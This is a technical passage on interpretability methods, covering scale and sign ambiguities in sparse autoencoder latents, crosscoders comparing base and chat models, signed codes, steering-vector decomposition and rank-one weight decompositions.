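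However, TopK compares the pre-activations of different latents. Suppose k = 1 and two latents have pre-activations of 5 and 3, so TopK keeps the first. Rescaling the first latent by c = 0.1 lowers its pre-activation to 0.5. TopK then keeps the second latent instead, and the output changes. Only rescaling every latent by the same c is guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

BatchTopK pools the pre-activations from a batch of N inputs and keeps the kN largest, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. The code for one input therefore depends on the rest of the batch. At test time, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), a single threshold estimated from the training data replaces the ranking. If all the pre-activations are then multiplied by the same positive factor, the threshold has to be multiplied by it too to keep the same latents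 active.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. A latent with a pre-activation of 5 and a threshold of 2 therefore has a coefficient of 5. Rescaling the latent with c = 0.1 lowers the pre-activation to 0.5, so the coefficient would become zero if the threshold stayed at 2. If the threshold is also rescaled, to 0.2, the output doesn't change. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, combines JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents. That number doesn't depend on scale, so neither the outputs nor the penalty determines the scale of a latent.

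| Rule for choosing active latents | Rescaling that leaves every output unchanged |
|---|---|
| ReLU | any c for each latent |
| TopK on raw pre-activations | one c shared by all latents |
| BatchTopK at test time | one c shared by all latents and the threshold |
| TopK or BatchTopK on coefficient times decoder norm | any c for each latent |
| JumpReLU | any c for each latent, applied to its threshold as well |

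If the decoder also has to have unit norm, c = 1 is the only option in every row.

Two autoencoders that compute the same function but scale a latent differently could diverge if training continued. JumpReLU's thresholds receive a gradient only from pre-activations within a narrow window around them, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a window of fixed width, so shrinking a latent puts more of its pre-activations inside the window.

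### Shrinkage

A unit-norm decoder stops the rescaling trick, but the L1 penalty still acts on the size of the coefficients. Take a latent with a write direction of length 1 whose contribution ought to have length g, and suppose nothing else is active. Training then minimizes

(g − a)² + λa

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = g − λ/2, or a = 0 if g is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a true strength of 5 becomes 4.5, a strength of 1 becomes 0.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. Weak contributions lose proportionally more, so the 5-to-1 ratio between the first two strengths becomes 9 to 1.

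Real encoders can't choose each coefficient separately like this, but they still show the bias. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure it with a number γ, which is 1 if the reconstructions have the right size and less than 1 if they are systematically too small. Standard autoencoders had γ below 1, and a stronger penalty lowered it further. Their alternative, the Gated autoencoder, uses one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to set the size of its coefficient, and penalizes only the first. Gated autoencoders had γ of about 1 and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. TopK, and JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents, avoid this source of shrinkage because neither penalizes the size of the coefficients.

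Shrinkage changes the contributions themselves, so it is not a gauge freedom. It makes the product aᵢ‖wᵢ‖ too small, even though that product is gauge-invariant. Scaling the coefficients back up does not always fix this, because the penalty may also have made the learned directions worse.

Older papers often call this effect "feature suppression", which can be confused with suppression in the sense of lowering a token's logit. If a latent should add 2 to the "Paris" logit but adds only 1.8 because of shrinkage, it still promotes "Paris".

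A Gated autoencoder can bring back the old loophole if the penalty is the gate's pre-activation times the decoder norm. Dividing a feature's decoder vector by 10 and multiplying only the magnitude calculation by 10 leaves the output unchanged but cuts the penalty to a tenth. An auxiliary loss term trains the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct x, but in the original design it uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it can't increase the decoder norm. This probably explains why Anthropic's researchers, writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, found that the decoder norm kept shrinking when they left it unconstrained. They had to unfreeze the decoder in the auxiliary term to make the method work.

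### Which magnitudes can be compared

The safest comparison is between one latent's activations on different inputs, because the scale factor c multiplies both activations and cancels in their ratio. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows a latent that reaches about 57 on the question "When were you scared?" and about 16 on "When are people scared?". The latent responds about 3.6 times as strongly to the question about the model itself, and rescaling the latent would not change that ratio.

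Even so, the first input doesn't necessarily contain 3.6 times as much of something. A preprint version of the Gated paper, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), explains that a ReLU latent's threshold sets both when the latent turns on and the zero point for its magnitude. If a latent turns on at a projection of 1, projections of 2 and 3 give coefficients of 1 and 2, so the coefficient doubles although the projection grows by only half. A JumpReLU latent with the same threshold and no bias would give 2 and 3.

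The number to compare between two latents of the same autoencoder is aᵢ‖wᵢ‖, the length of each latent's contribution. A coefficient of 5 on a write direction of length 0.2 gives a contribution of length 1, while a coefficient of 0.5 on a write direction of length 10 gives one of length 5. The longer contribution doesn't necessarily have the larger effect on the model's output, which also depends on the vector's direction and how later layers process it.

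Comparisons between dictionaries also need common units. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean from every input and scale the result to length 1, so a coefficient of 0.5 on a unit write direction means a contribution half as long as the scaled input. Other researchers apply one scaling factor to the whole dataset, or none. Raw activations can differ greatly in length. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports an average length of about 407 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B and 6.3 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. At those layers, a contribution of length 6 would be nearly as long as a typical activation in Mistral, but only about 1.5% as long as one in Qwen.

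Dividing each contribution's length by the length of the input puts both dictionaries on the same scale. But it doesn't correct for different amounts of shrinkage, and the dictionaries may also divide up the same activations differently.

### Dependence on the length of the input

A large coefficient can also mean that the input vector was long. Leaving out the biases, the pre-activation is

r · x = ‖r‖ ‖x‖ cos(r, x)

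where the cosine measures how well the two directions line up. With ‖r‖ = 1, an input of length 400 and cosine 0.2 scores 80, while an input of length 100 and cosine 0.6 scores only 60. An explainer who sorts inputs by coefficient will put the worse match at the top of the list.

Most modern transformers discard much of this length information. Before each layer reads the residual stream, RMSNorm divides the vector by its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain. Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping lengths did, measured by KL divergence. Length still matters somewhat, because adding the same vector changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

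They therefore replaced the dot product in the encoder with

eᵝ ‖x‖ᵅ cos(r, x)

where x is measured from b₀ and training chooses α and β. Setting α = 1 gives back an ordinary dot product, up to a constant, and α = 0 makes the score depend on direction alone. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens' worth of activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using BatchTopK. Training settled on α ≈ 0.26, so doubling the input's length raises the score by about 20% instead of 100%. When each latent had its own exponent, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Some dependence on length seems to be necessary, because the decoder still has to rebuild vectors of different lengths. In an early trial with pure cosine scores and no learned scale, 97% of the latents stopped activating altogether.

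| | Dot product | Shared exponent | One exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Probing accuracy with one latent | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Latents judged interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

The probing test measures how well the single best latent classifies texts, averaged over eight tasks such as identifying the language. To find out where the 14.6-point improvement came from, Naihin and Stambler matched latents that pointed in the same direction and activated on the same tokens in both dictionaries. They found only 8,661 matches. The 55,789 unmatched latents in the standard dictionary had 86% of their activations on the longest quarter of tokens. About 87% of the improvement came from latents that the standard autoencoder had not learned.

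The unmatched latents may still be useful. A language model judged about a fifth of latents interpretable in every version, and Naihin and Stambler accept that the standard dictionary may hold information that their eight tasks don't test. They also report that the standard autoencoder rebuilt the longest quarter of tokens at 9.5 times their true length. That is hard to reconcile with the 77% of variance it explained overall, since errors that large on a quarter of the tokens would normally make the overall figure strongly negative. The probing result, which held up over three training seeds, is safer evidence.

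The cosine score still gained 5 to 7 points under ordinary TopK, where tokens don't compete with each other, so competition between tokens can't be the whole explanation either. In that setting, the input's length multiplies every dot product on a token by the same number, so it can affect the ranking only through the biases. Naihin and Stambler also blame the lengths of the read directions, whose influence the cosine score removes along with that of the input's length. The effect of these lengths is closely related to the arbitrary scale of a latent, because TopK selects a latent with a long read direction more often than its alignment with the input warrants.

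The cosine score doesn't always do better. The standard autoencoder beat it by 3.5 points on sentiment, where the input's length ‖x‖ may carry useful information. On Gemma 2 2B the cosine score gained only 3.4 points, and it lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, an older normalization step that also subtracts the mean. The work appeared at an ICML 2026 workshop and covers models of up to 8 billion parameters. An easy precaution for an explainer is to list ‖x‖ beside each top-activating example and check whether the ranking still holds after removing the effect of length.

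### Crosscoders and the ratio of decoder norms

Folding in the decoder norm makes a magnitude gauge-invariant, but an invariant number can still mislead. The clearest case comes from crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024 to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. A crosscoder looks at the activations of both models on the same text and gives each latent a single coefficient f but two write directions, d_base for the original model and d_chat for the version trained to chat. If a latent represents something that only the chat model has, d_base should be close to zero. The usual measure is

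Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A value of 1 means only the chat model uses the latent, 0 means only the base model does, and ½ means the latent has equal norms in the two models. Minder and colleagues label latents above 0.9 "chat-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared".

Multiplying f by c and dividing both write directions by c leaves Δ unchanged, because c cancels in the fraction. But Δ depends on the units of each model's activations. If the chat model's activations were twice as long, a latent used equally by both models would score 0.75 instead of 0.5. Minder and colleagues observed a smaller shift of this kind, but the sparsity penalty caused a bigger problem.

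The original crosscoder penalizes f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), summed over latents. This penalty is also gauge-invariant, and it can produce false chat-only latents in two ways.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty reduces one model's contribution to zero even though the concept is present in both models. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, so its true Δ is 0.75. In the simplified shrinkage calculation above, a penalty strength of 1 reduces each contribution by 0.5. The chat contribution falls to 0.5 and the base contribution to zero, so Δ becomes 1. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the two models' concatenated activation vectors would be less prone to this. It would penalize √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), which puts less pressure on the smaller norm as that norm approaches zero. The crosscoder penalizes the sum of the two norms, so the pressure stays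 constant.

In **latent decoupling**, a crosscoder learns a chat-only latent and a base-only latent in place of one shared latent. A shared latent with f = 2 and two write directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two separate latents, each with f = 2 and one write direction of length 1, give the same reconstructions and the same total penalty, 2 + 2 = 4, so the loss is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly parallel write directions (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs activated mainly in different contexts, so some reflect a real difference in when the two models use the same direction.

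To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues went back to the activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes a latent's chat contribution f d_chat and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations h:

β_base = argmin over β of Σ ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖²

They compute β_chat the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat is close to 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and close to 1 for one equally present in both models. To distinguish the two failures, they compute ν separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its error. The missing concept appears in the base reconstruction after latent decoupling and in the base error after complete shrinkage.

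They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, ranking latents by coefficient times the sum of the decoder norms. This removes the direct penalty on the norms. It also favors a shared latent over a decoupled pair, because the pair uses up two of the available places instead of one. The table shows how many latents had a Δ of at least 0.9, and how many of those were false by the standard of ν > 0.6:

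| Models compared | L1: fine-tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

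Between half and nearly all of the L1 crosscoders' apparent discoveries were false. The zeros in the last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK, since any method that produces no discoveries will also have no false ones.

Both Δ and ν are gauge-invariant, because rescaling a latent leaves f d_chat, and therefore β, unchanged. Δ describes the decoder that training produced, including any effects of the penalty, while ν tests the latent against the base model's activations. Gauge invariance is necessary for a quantity to describe the model, but it isn't sufficient.

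A causal test on Gemma 2 2B supports this reading. Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions near the start of each response were from the real chat model's. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. Among the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, those with the highest Δ did no better than the rest. Ranking the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling brought the upper half almost level with BatchTopK's, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful chat latents that ranking by Δ did not pick out.

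## Sign in sparse autoencoders: one-sided latents, opposed pairs and signed codes

A latent's sign, unlike its scale, is not arbitrary in a standard sparse autoencoder. Take a latent with pre-activation u and write direction w, which contributes ReLU(u)w. Reversing its read direction, bias and write direction turns u into −u and w into −w, so the contribution becomes −ReLU(−u)w. The result is a different latent:

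| | Input with u = 3 | Input with u = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original latent | 3w | 0 |
| Reversed latent | 0 | −3w |

In an opposed pair, one latent has activation ReLU(u) and decoder direction w, and the other has activation ReLU(−u) and direction −w. They are never active on the same input, so each needs its own description. Their contributions add up to uw, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. Together they therefore form an ordinary linear component of the kind PCA returns, and a one-sided latent is half of one.

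JumpReLU and TopK remove the sign freedom too. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive all three rules from one problem. Given the pre-activations u, find the coefficients a that minimize

½‖a − u‖² + λR(a), with every aᵢ ≥ 0

The rules differ only in the penalty R. For JumpReLU, R counts the nonzero coefficients. Keeping a positive pre-activation then adds λ to the objective, while setting it to zero adds half its square, so keeping it gives the lower total only when it exceeds √(2λ). A negative pre-activation always becomes zero, the nearest allowed value. TopK usually includes a ReLU to zero negative pre-activations too, but this rarely matters in practice because there are so many more latents than k that the k largest pre-activations are nearly always positive.

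### Three uses of "negative"

Since the coefficients can't be negative, the word "negative" in work on sparse autoencoders usually refers to some other number.

A negative value reported for a latent may be its pre-activation. Any negative pre-activation gives a coefficient of zero, so −0.1 and −50 have the same effect. The sign also doesn't show whether the input points along or against the latent's direction, because the pre-activation includes a bias. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives an example from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. Typical activations point strongly away from the direction of latent 4888, but a large positive bias brings the pre-activation back to around zero.

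A negative entry in the decoder vector means that the latent lowers one coordinate of the residual stream when it is active, which is hard to interpret alone. A negative dot product between the write direction and a token's unembedding direction is more useful. Because the coefficient is never negative, an active latent's direct effect is to lower that token's logit from what it would be without the latent. It is therefore fair to say that the latent "suppresses" the token, which wasn't fair to say of the two-sided component in the "Paris" example. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked at the 100 tokens that each latent in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most. For 114 latents, at least 90% of the tokens on one of these lists began with the same letter.

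Finally, a researcher may impose a negative coefficient, for example by adding −5w to a model's activations to steer it. The autoencoder never uses the latent this way, so no text in the training data shows what a coefficient of −5 means.

### Opposed pairs

When both directions along a line carry information, a one-sided autoencoder needs two latents with nearly opposite write directions to represent what one signed component could.

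Sun and colleagues found many such pairs among dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They compared each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two read directions by that of the two write directions, and took the largest product as the latent's antipodality score. If both cosines are close to −1, the score is close to 1. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues report finding none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend held across JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, and across Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small.

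One pair accounted for most of the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. PCA would return that line as one component with an arbitrary sign, while the autoencoder returns two latents with fixed signs.

The dense latents don't seem to be an accident of training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace they span from the layer-25 activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents than one trained after the same was done for an equal number of ordinary latents. The pairing, however, seems to come from requiring the code to be nonnegative. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, notes that the pairs disappear when the autoencoder can use negative coefficients.

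Dorrell also works out when a pair is the best solution, for the simplest possible data: a single number x that varies from input to input. The autoencoder has a bias b and pays an L1 penalty on its coefficients. If the penalty is weak and the reconstruction nearly perfect, the total cost is proportional to the sum of |x − b| over the inputs, and the median minimizes that sum. Here are two sets of five inputs:

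- With values 0, 0, 0, 2 and 5, the median is 0. One latent covers the rest, with coefficients of 2 and 5, and the coefficients add up to 7.
- With values 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5, the median is 2. One latent covers 4 and 5, an opposed latent covers 0 and 1, and the coefficients add up to 8. A single latent starting from a bias of 0 would need a total of 12.

In general, a variable gets one latent if it is at its minimum more than half the time, and an opposed pair otherwise. Each latent in a pair is active on at most half the inputs, which fits the 10% to 50% that Sun and colleagues report. The theory covers an idealized autoencoder with one-dimensional data, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

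The values in the second set of inputs run from 0 to 5 and could be a plain amount, such as the distance from the start of a paragraph. The optimal dictionary still splits them into "more than the median" and "less than the median", so finding two opposed latents doesn't show that the model represents two opposite concepts.

In some opposed pairs, the meaning of each end seems to change from text to text. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents 7541 and 2009 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model toward each end of such pairs and asked a language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs they list, the judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other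 texts. They suggest that these directions may track whichever topic is currently active, though they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words. If the directions do track the active topic, a fixed label for either end would be wrong on most texts.

### Letting coefficients be negative

Zhu and colleagues drop the condition aᵢ ≥ 0. Their rule, AbsTopK, keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. With k = 2 and pre-activations of 5, −4 and 3, TopK keeps 5 and 3, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4. One latent can then represent two opposite directions. In their main example, a latent has a positive coefficient on "man" and a negative one on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

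They compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU at two layers in each of four models, from Pythia 70M to Qwen3 4B, and reported that it reconstructed activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity. It also did best at all eight layers on a test that ablates latents to stop a classifier from using a spurious cue such as gender. It scored 0.25 on average, against 0.21 for JumpReLU and 0.19 for TopK, where 1 would be a complete repair. In concept probing, it came first at six layers and last at the other two.

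The gains in steering were smaller. At layer 18 of Qwen3 4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the model's safety score on the HarmBench test from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 79.1 for JumpReLU and 78.2 for TopK. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK, 75.0 with JumpReLU and 75.2 with TopK. Steering with a difference of means, which requires labeled examples, beat AbsTopK on HarmBench in three of the four settings.

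Other results are less favorable to AbsTopK. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of autoencoder on one layer's outputs in Pythia 1B, with about 64 active latents per token. AbsTopK explained 66.6% of the variance, compared with 71.1% for a one-sided Gated autoencoder of the same width and 74.1% for their signed version of the Gated design. Negative coefficients may help, but the encoder and the training objective evidently matter too. Wieciech and colleagues did not use the spurious-cue test because a 2026 audit had questioned its reliability.

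Signed coefficients make a latent's sign arbitrary again. Reversing its read direction, bias and write direction changes its pre-activation from u to −u, but AbsTopK selects latents by |u|, so the same latents are selected and every contribution stays the same. A second training run could just as well give "woman" the positive coefficient. In the design by Wieciech and colleagues, each latent can have different thresholds and gains for positive and negative values, but swapping those settings along with the signs also leaves every contribution unchanged.

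In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define a reproducible autoencoder as one whose training runs yield nearly the same dictionary and coefficients after reordering the latents and flipping some of their signs. They prefer signed codes despite this sign ambiguity, partly because the classical proofs that a sparse code is unique don't apply to dictionaries with opposed write directions. Those proofs require any two directions to have a low absolute cosine similarity, and an opposed pair has nearly the highest possible. A one-sided code fixes the sign of each latent, but it can fill the dictionary with such pairs.

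### Do the two ends mean opposite things?

Zhu and colleagues did not test descriptions of both ends. They skipped the automated interpretability test in their benchmark suite because earlier work had questioned its reliability. So the direct evidence for opposite meanings is their example of "man" and "woman".

Wieciech and colleagues ran such a test on 150 latents from their signed autoencoders that were active in both directions. Two language models received 12 text excerpts for each side, without labels or activation strengths. They described each side, then classified the relation between the two. The models agreed on 135 latents, of which only two (1.5%) had sides with clearly opposite meanings. One of these separated concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones.

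| Two sides compared | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Signed Gated latent | 64% |
| AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Nearly opposed pair of one-sided Gated latents | 63% |
| Sides of different latents, paired at random | 65% |

The two judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50). When both sets of excerpts came from the same side of one latent, they recognized a relation only 75% of the time. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the signed latents. But they correctly labeled all four test items with clear opposites, so clear opposition was probably rare in these models, which have 1 to 3 billion parameters.

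Wieciech and colleagues motivated their design with the contrast between "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", but they acknowledge that the training objective doesn't favor such contrasts. It rewards putting two features on one latent if they seldom occur together and the reconstruction stays accurate, whatever the features mean. With half as many latents, their autoencoder came within 0.025 of the one-sided Gated autoencoder's fraction of variance explained at all six sites they tested. But because the two sides of a signed latent may be unrelated in meaning, an explainer should describe each separately rather than infer one description by negating the other.

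### Signed directions with nonnegative coefficients

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, keep the coefficients nonnegative without using an encoder. They study MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately through a large set of neurons. Collecting the neurons' activations on many tokens as the columns of a matrix A, they look for

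A ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y ≥ 0

Each column of Z is a feature, a combination of neurons with positive or negative weights. Y holds the coefficients, one for each feature and token. Reversing a column of Z would require reversing a row of Y, which the constraint forbids, so the sign is fixed. The scale is still free, and so is some mixing. For two features,

z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ = z₁(y₁ + y₂) + (z₂ − z₁)y₂

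and both coefficients on the right are nonnegative if y₁ and y₂ are. The second feature has changed from z₂ to z₂ − z₁, yet the reconstruction is exactly the same. Shafran and colleagues restrict this freedom by keeping only the largest weights in each column of Z, since z₂ − z₁ generally involves more neurons than z₂.

A feature with a nonnegative coefficient can suppress some tokens while promoting others, because the signs of its effects come from its direction and the coefficient only sets their strength. Shafran and colleagues found a feature for each day of the week. Amplifying the neurons that belonged only to Wednesday's feature raised the logit of "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered that of "Friday" by 4.3. Amplifying the neurons that all seven features shared raised every day's logit by 4.7 to 6.0.

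For their steering tests, they tried each feature f and its negation −f, because some features may suppress the concept in their description. For each sign, they generated eight samples at each of seven strengths, 112 continuations in all, and kept the best combination of strength and sign. By this measure, 100 features from their method steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B better than sparse autoencoder features at every layer tested. Taking the better sign is a fair test of whether a direction is connected with a concept, but the resulting score doesn't show whether positive coefficients promote or suppress it.

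### Decomposing steering vectors

Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behavior. Such a vector typically strengthens some features and weakens others. A sparse autoencoder with one-sided latents can describe only the strengthening, because its latents can't take negative values.

Mayne and colleagues studied corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They used 340 multiple-choice questions, each followed once by the corrigible answer and once by the other. The steering vector v is the average difference between the activations h for the two versions. If the autoencoder reconstructs both well, the shared bias cancels and

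h⁺ − h⁻ ≈ (a₁⁺ − a₁⁻)w₁ + (a₂⁺ − a₂⁻)w₂ + …

A latent's coefficient in this difference is negative when it is more active on the non-corrigible answer. That was true of 51.2% of the latents active on either kind of prompt. Running v itself through the encoder gives all of these latents a coefficient of zero, which makes them look irrelevant.

It can also make an irrelevant latent look important. Latent 14004 was active on non-corrigible answers and not on corrigible ones, so v points away from that latent's direction. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either, but its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of 14004. A step away from 14004 is therefore partly a step toward 3517, and the encoder gave 3517 a positive coefficient. Even the best positive multiple of 3517's direction approximates a step away from 14004 poorly, with an error 57% as long as the step, since √(1 − 0.82²)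 ≈ 0.57.

Separately, the encoder's biases dominated the decomposition, because steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations. The corrigibility vector gave latents 4888 and 15603 coefficients of 95.04 and 36.34, while a vector of zeros gave them 89.06 and 35.94. Lengthening the steering vector doesn't solve this, because the biases offset components that all normal activations share, and the subtraction has removed those components.

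Mayne and colleagues discuss several remedies. Gradient pursuit keeps the autoencoder's write directions but replaces its encoder with a search for a few coefficients that rebuild the vector. Another method starts from the encoder's coefficients and then optimizes them. Both can avoid the problem with the biases, but they still have to allow negative coefficients and need a way to choose between "away from 14004" and "toward 3517". Mayne and colleagues themselves propose decomposing the two activations separately and subtracting the coefficients, as in the formula above. The encoder then receives only normal activations, and the subtraction can produce negative coefficients, but the result has two reconstruction errors instead of one. They left testing this to future work.

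Later signed autoencoders such as AbsTopK can represent the negative projections directly. But the vector would be unlike anything in their training data, so it is still necessary to decompose the original activations first.

### Steering with a negative coefficient

Suppose a one-sided latent for French cities has a coefficient of 5 on some input. Subtracting 5w removes its contribution, and the result should resemble the activation for a text without the concept. Subtracting 10w leaves a contribution of −5w, but the autoencoder still assigns the latent a coefficient of zero. Training never required −w to represent anything, and it isn't clear what the opposite of a French city would be. If the dictionary contains an opposed latent, its examples can suggest what −w does, but the evidence from dense pairs and signed latents gives little reason to expect −w to represent an opposite concept.

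The size of the step matters too. For a step of size s along a direction, the change in the model's output is roughly

sA + s²B

where A and B depend on the direction and the input. Reversing the step gives −sA + s²B. Very small steps in opposite directions therefore have nearly opposite effects along any direction whatever, but as the step grows, so does the part that is the same both ways. That part may be nothing more than general damage to the model's predictions.

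Wieciech and colleagues measured how opposite the effects of a latent's two signs were. They pushed each latent to the high end of its positive range and then of its negative range, and correlated the resulting changes in the log-probabilities of every possible next token. They reversed the sign of the correlation, so a score of 1 means exactly opposite changes and −1 means the same changes. Their signed latents averaged 0.83, and AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Steps of the same length along random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because stepping either way mostly made the predictions worse. Nearly opposed pairs of one-sided latents scored no better, at −0.38 to −0.71. The result for pairs must depend on how closely they were matched, since two exactly opposite write directions would lie on a single line.

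A signed latent can push the model's predictions in opposite directions even when its two sides don't have opposite meanings. With a one-sided latent, using a negative coefficient to remove a concept is safer than using it to produce the concept's opposite. Zhu and colleagues' unlearning test covers only removal. They set latents for hazardous biology to negative values whenever the latents activate, then check that the model does worse on questions about that subject and about as well as before on others.

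## Rank-one weight components: paired signs, scales and mixtures

A standard sparse autoencoder fixes the sign of a latent by forbidding negative coefficients. Weight decompositions have no comparable constraint. A weight matrix can multiply any input vector, so the coefficient of a rank-one component can be positive or negative. Negating both of the component's vectors leaves the component unchanged but flips the coefficient's sign, so the sign depends on which of the two equivalent pairs training produced.

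### From whole parameter vectors to rank-one pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of vectors. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains these components to add up to the original weights and favors components that have low rank and span few layers. To keep few components active on each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each one matters and adds up only the ones with the highest estimates. It trains this partial network to give the same output as the full one.

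An APD component has a definite sign, because the components must sum to the network's weights and negating one would change that sum. But each component uses as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on how many components the researcher keeps active.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by splitting each weight matrix M into a sum of rank-one subcomponents UVᵀ, with U as the write direction and V as the read direction. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also trains a function that predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, on each input. It then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

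m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g = 1, the mask is always 1. If g = 0, it can be anything from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may stay, shrink or disappear. Training tries to keep the network's output the same under these masks while making the importances as small as possible. A low importance thus amounts to a prediction that removing some or all of the subcomponent won't matter.

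Random masks can miss the worst cases. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a 2026 method by Bushnaq and colleagues, adds an optimizer that searches for the most damaging masks. They used it to split a small language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use.

With every mask set to 1, the rebuilt model predicted text almost as well as the original, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71. But 20 steps of adversarial search produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's predictions, and 320 steps produced 40.2, compared with about 67 when all the weight matrices are deleted. Removing some combinations of subcomponents that the importances mark as removable therefore changes the predictions greatly, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition needn't withstand an unlimited search to be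 useful.

### The free factor

Flipping or rescaling a subcomponent means replacing U with cU and V with V/c for some nonzero c. VPD's training loss is the same for every c, because it depends on the masked products UVᵀ, how well their sum matches M, and the causal importances, none of which change with c. Weight decay, a common addition that pulls weights toward zero, would have favored equal lengths for U and V, but Bushnaq and colleagues set it to zero for the decomposition. Even with weight decay, c could still be positive or negative.

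The lengths of U and V partly reflect where training started. Under gradient descent with very small steps, ‖U‖² − ‖V‖² would never change, because a loss that depends only on UVᵀ changes both squared lengths at the same rate. VPD uses a variant of Adam, which doesn't preserve this difference exactly but doesn't make it more meaningful.

Shrinking V can't lower a causal importance, so this loss doesn't create the loophole that an L1 penalty creates in an autoencoder. It also avoids one source of shrinkage, a penalty on the size of components. In two toy models where Bushnaq and colleagues knew the true components, SPD's weight vectors averaged 99% and 101% of the correct length. APD, which does penalize component size, had recovered vectors with about 90% of the correct length.

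Bushnaq and colleagues call ‖U‖(V · x), the product they use to compare subcomponents, the subcomponent activation. Here is how it responds to c when U = (0, 2) and V · x = 3:

| | Original | c = 10 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V · x | 3 | 0.3 | −3 |
| Length of U | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Subcomponent activation | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Contribution | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |

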